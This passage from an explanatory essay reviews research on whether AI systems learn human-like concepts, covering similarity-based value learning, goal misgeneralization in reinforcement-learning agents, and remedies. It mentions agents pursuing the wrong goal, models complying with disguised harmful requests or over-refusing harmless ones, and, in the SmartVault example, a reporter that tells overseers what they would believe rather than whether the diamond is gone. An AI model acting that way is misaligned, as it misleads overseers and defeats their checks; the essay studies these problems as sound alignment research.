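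However, the instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's view of a situation, but not that they would do so unprompted. The researchers also helped the joint method by specifying the one misunderstanding it needed to consider. Overlooking a notch is closer to ignorance than to grouping things in an unfamiliar way, so the results give more direct support for modelling what a person notices and knows than for the title's claim about concepts.

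### Do human-like representations help with learning values?

Suppose that an AI assistant has learned that stealing sweets and stealing a coin each score −2 on a moral scale from −3 to 3. It now has to predict the score of another theft. In a simplified case analysed by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, the prediction is

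score = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known scores, c is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and d is the similarity of the known actions to each other. If c is 0.8 and d is 0.6, the assistant predicts −2. If its representation makes the new theft look quite different from the others, so that c is only 0.2, it predicts −0.5. It may then try the action to find out.

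To test this with real judgements, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. They had 200 people rate the actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness and loyalty, and another 200 judge how similar pairs of actions were. They also had 20 language models judge similarity, and gave each set of similarity judgements to a simple learning program. The program learned from feedback on half of the actions, then chose among the other half without feedback.

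Models with more human-like similarities generally chose better. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and the average score on new actions was 0.63, and it was positive for nine of the ten scales. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty depends on a person's own abilities. These correlations could have other causes, since more capable models may have both better moral information and more human-like similarities. But when the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarities towards the human ones, every model performed better, which is stronger evidence that human-likeness helps.

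In a control experiment, the program judged similarity only by the length of the descriptions. It made 438 bad moral choices out of 1,000 on new actions, compared with 18 when it used human similarities. When the goal was to choose long descriptions, the length-based program was expected to do better than the one using human similarities. It did better during learning but slightly worse on new actions.

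Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models choose actions directly. The correlation with average score fell to 0.1, mainly because most of these models made almost no bad choices. Either human-like similarities matter less for such models, or the test was too easy for them.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used harder tests. It compared the internal representations of 23 language models with human judgements of everyday actions. In 18 of the models, typical acts of care and typical acts of harm had similar representations, although we would expect opposite ones. The researchers then trained four models in two ways, both based on the same set of about 250,000 human moral judgements.

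Training the models to prefer the right answers made their stated judgements much more accurate but left their representations almost unchanged. Training their representations to match human similarities improved their stated judgements only a little. But this representation training made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests in disguised wording, whereas training on answers generally made them more likely to.

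The human categories may not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers shuffled the judgements among the actions, the same training still produced between a fifth and two thirds of the improvement on one standard test. Some real structure may have survived the shuffling, because the researchers picked the version of each shuffled model that best matched human similarities. Three of the four models also refused harmless requests more often after training on the true similarities. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a language model must have human moral concepts because it gives the right moral answers.

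### How far do the results on vision carry over?

An image classifier that mistakes a cat for an elephant only outputs a wrong label, but an agent can act on the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When later mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch the agent's preference from colour to shape. The training mazes evidently left to chance which concept the agent learned, much as photographs do for a classifier.

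Results from classifiers may understate the danger for agents. The 30% error rate in the two-rule example assumes that the choice of pictures doesn't depend on the model's mistakes. An agent that used the texture rule to search for the best "cat" could choose a fur rug every time. But results from classifiers may also overstate how badly an agent's concepts will fit ours. An agent that has to feed cats will soon learn that a rug isn't a cat because it doesn't eat, and a classifier never gets this kind of correction.

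Language models learn from human descriptions, so the mismatches in older image classifiers probably exaggerate the gap between language models' concepts and human ones. But fluent use of a word doesn't establish what it means. In their 2024 paper, Rane and colleagues cite Quine's story of a linguist who sees someone point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and the linguist's observations fit all three.

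Some evidence suggests that language models fill in meanings differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and language models list for abstract concepts. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings and inner states, and their answers were more like one another's than like people's. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do.

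Human text also teaches a model to predict what people would say, which is the main ability a human simulator needs. Learning from descriptions may therefore make both the intended concept and the simulator easier to learn.

A model can also have a concept without being guided by it, as OpenCLIP's use of shape showed. Developers may therefore only need to connect an existing concept to the model's choices, which should take fewer examples than teaching a new one. But finding a concept inside a model does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

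### Choosing a remedy

The most direct remedy is more varied training data. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of each level, so agents learn to run to the end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough to make an agent handle coins anywhere. Similarly, if the shape and texture rules disagreed on 10% of the training pictures of cats instead of 1%, the texture rule would be right only 90% of the time, and training would push the model much harder to abandon it.

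To make training data richer, someone has to know what to vary, and the KataGo results show that a flaw can survive many examples of the right kind. The data also needs correct labels, so it can't help with tampering that nobody can detect.

Training on human similarity judgements doesn't require anyone to foresee the confusion. If a person picks a fur rug as the odd one out beside a cat and a bronze statue of a cat, they have favoured shape over texture, even if no one was thinking about that distinction. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that such training can change something that training on answers does not.

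The weakness of this remedy is that it teaches an AI how things seem to particular people. Wynn and colleagues, for example, used ratings only from English-speaking internet users in the United States. People would also judge a perfect fake diamond to be just like a real one, so in the SmartVault this remedy could push the reporter towards the human simulator.

The most efficient way to find out which concept a model has learned is to test it on cases where the candidate concepts disagree. If the company chose 20 pictures on which the shape and texture rules differ, a model with the texture rule would get all 20 wrong. Such cases can also help in training, even without labels. *CoinRun* (2023) let an agent called ACE continue learning on levels where the coin was no longer at the end, without telling it what earned a reward. ACE then got the coin 72% of the time, 16 percentage points above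 the study's baseline, while a standard agent was less than 4 points above it.

But someone has to think of the candidates. A model might pass every test of shape against texture and still count certain patches of noise as cats. Correcting the concept afterwards may also mean revising others. *Alignment Games* (2026), which is about people and AI systems working on a shared task, points out that changing one part of someone's interpretation can require changes in the rest. For instance, if a company teaches its model that a bronze statue is not a cat, it may also have to revise what the model counts as a dog.

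Tests on disagreements seem the best place to start for a model like the cat finder, because they show whether the other remedies are needed and whether they have worked. In the SmartVault, the useful cases are those where the diamond is gone but everyone who watches the video would say it is there. A trusted operator can create some of these cases, but only with tricks that people can think of. For other tricks, no set of labelled answers will separate the translator from the simulator, so developers would have to favour the translator based on how it computes its answers, as Christiano and colleagues tried to do.
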